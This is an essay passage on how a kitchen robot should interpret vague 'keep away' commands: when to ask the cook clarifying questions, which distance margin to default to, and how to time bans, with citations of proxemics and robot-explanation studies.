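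Fourteen people then rated the resulting robot paths for riskiness. The paths got the best mark in 134 of 224 ratings, while paths that a person had steered by remote control got it in only 62. The raters judged only risk, so a needlessly wide detour didn't lower a path's rating, and the results don't show that the robot chooses distances better than people do. Designers who tune margins on such ratings may end up with robots that keep too far away.

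### Should a robot ask every time?

A robot could ask whenever a command leaves out the distance or duration. A cook who tells it to stay away knows why, and the robot often can't find out by looking. Asking takes a few seconds, whereas a wrong guess can lead to a scald or a floor that stays greasy for months. This argument for asking assumes that the cook can answer without much trouble and that the answer stays valid.

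People are noticeably worse at judging distances in units than at comparing them. *FlowBench* (2026) tested spatial reasoning about imagined changes to a scene. People answered 87.2 per cent of the comparison questions correctly, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3 per cent of the questions that contained a distance threshold. Two participants said that judging centimetres from a single picture felt unnatural. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2 and 85.6 per cent, though on a different selection of questions. Judging distances is easier in one's own kitchen than from a picture, but "How many centimetres?" still looks like a bad question to ask a cook, and the robot is better at measuring.

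The cook doesn't have to name a distance, however, because the robot can ask about its planned action, for example "May I drive past you along the counter?" In the 1.2 m aisle, the robot can get past with any margin below 0.7 m, measured to its edge, but not with a larger one. If it only needs to reach the far end of the kitchen, it makes little difference whether the cook would have said 20 or 40 cm.

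The same method works for time. Suppose the robot would visit the stove at 18:35 and again at 02:00. Bans that end when cooking stops at 18:40, when the stove is cool at 19:10, or at 20:00 all forbid the first visit and allow the second. Only a permanent ban forbids both, so the robot only needs to ask, "May I clean there tonight?"

Asking questions is practical only if there are few of them. Fang and colleagues needed 3.7 rounds per requirement on average, and up to 6.5 when they replaced their question writer with a general prompt. An engineer specifying a gearbox will put up with that, but a cook draining pasta won't, and may well stop giving the robot commands after a week of such conversations.

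A robot can talk too much even when what it says is useful. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) had a robot guide dog explain its movements to 12 people, two of them blind or visually impaired and the rest wearing eye masks. People generally gave higher ratings to a version that gave an explanation every three seconds than to one that gave one every two. The faster version also used more camera pictures, so the frequency may not be the only reason. Explanations also differ from questions, which demand an answer, but that should if anything make questions more tiring.

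The weakest assumption is that a person's answer will still apply the next time. In *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (2024), people chose how close a robot could come, once with a virtual robot and once with a real one. The two distances were the same for some people but differed by almost a metre for others. If a preference can change that much between a simulated robot and a real one, the distance someone enters in an app during set-up may not be the distance they want once the robot is in their home.

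Some answers can be reused. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, the robot stored what it had learned from corrections as reusable skills, and later needed to ask fewer questions, with no drop in its success rate. Those corrections were mostly about how to do a task, which changes less from day to day than where the cook is standing. For avoidance commands, it would help to store the reason along with the answer, because the robot can use "not past me while I'm carrying pans" to decide when to apply the rule again, which it can't do with "0.4 m" alone.

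On balance, the robot should ask only when the likely readings of a command lead to different behaviour and the difference matters to somebody, and it should ask which behaviour the person wants. It still needs a default to follow until it gets an answer. If a cook takes five seconds to reply, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s covers 1.5 m in that time.

### Choosing the larger extent

While the robot waits a few seconds for the cook to answer, it should clearly default to the larger of the plausible extents. This protects the cook if the robot has misunderstood, and the cook can always tell the robot to come closer.

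Suppose a cook asks a robot to keep away from the stove, and the plausible margins run from 0.2 to 0.8 m. If the robot always uses the largest margin, it can't get through the aisle, even if the cook meant 0.2 m. If there is no other way round, it can't clean the floor by the back door.

The same thing happens with distances from people. If the cook's centre is 0.25 m from the front of the stove, the robot's centre can be at most 0.7 m from the cook's, with the robot against the counter. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, people stopped the robot with lowered arms at 0.62 to 0.66 m on average. Keeping that distance would just leave the aisle open, but keeping the 0.88 m that suits 80 per cent of people would close it. Those distances are for a humanoid approaching a seated person, so they only illustrate the problem for a robot vacuum. Still, any distance chosen to satisfy nearly everyone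 will be too large for most individuals.

Gao and colleagues also calculated how much a wide margin restricts a robot. A robot that kept its arms stretched out, and so needed a wide margin, could reach 3 of 17 target distances between 0.8 and 1.6 m. A robot that could lower its arms on the way, instead of keeping the wide margin, could reach 10 under the same limit on how many people would stop it.

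People notice a robot that comes too close more easily than one that stays away, so their complaints will mostly be about margins that are too small. A system that learns from these complaints may widen its margins over the months, even though nobody wanted that.

The kitchen robot can change when it cleans, so closing the whole aisle from 18:00 to 19:10 barely disrupts its work if the far end can wait until night, but a permanent closure would be very disruptive. If the robot has to guess, it can therefore choose a generous distance as long as the ban ends, and it should get a person's agreement before making a wide ban permanent. Nobody is in the kitchen at 02:00, so it has to ask before the cook goes to bed.
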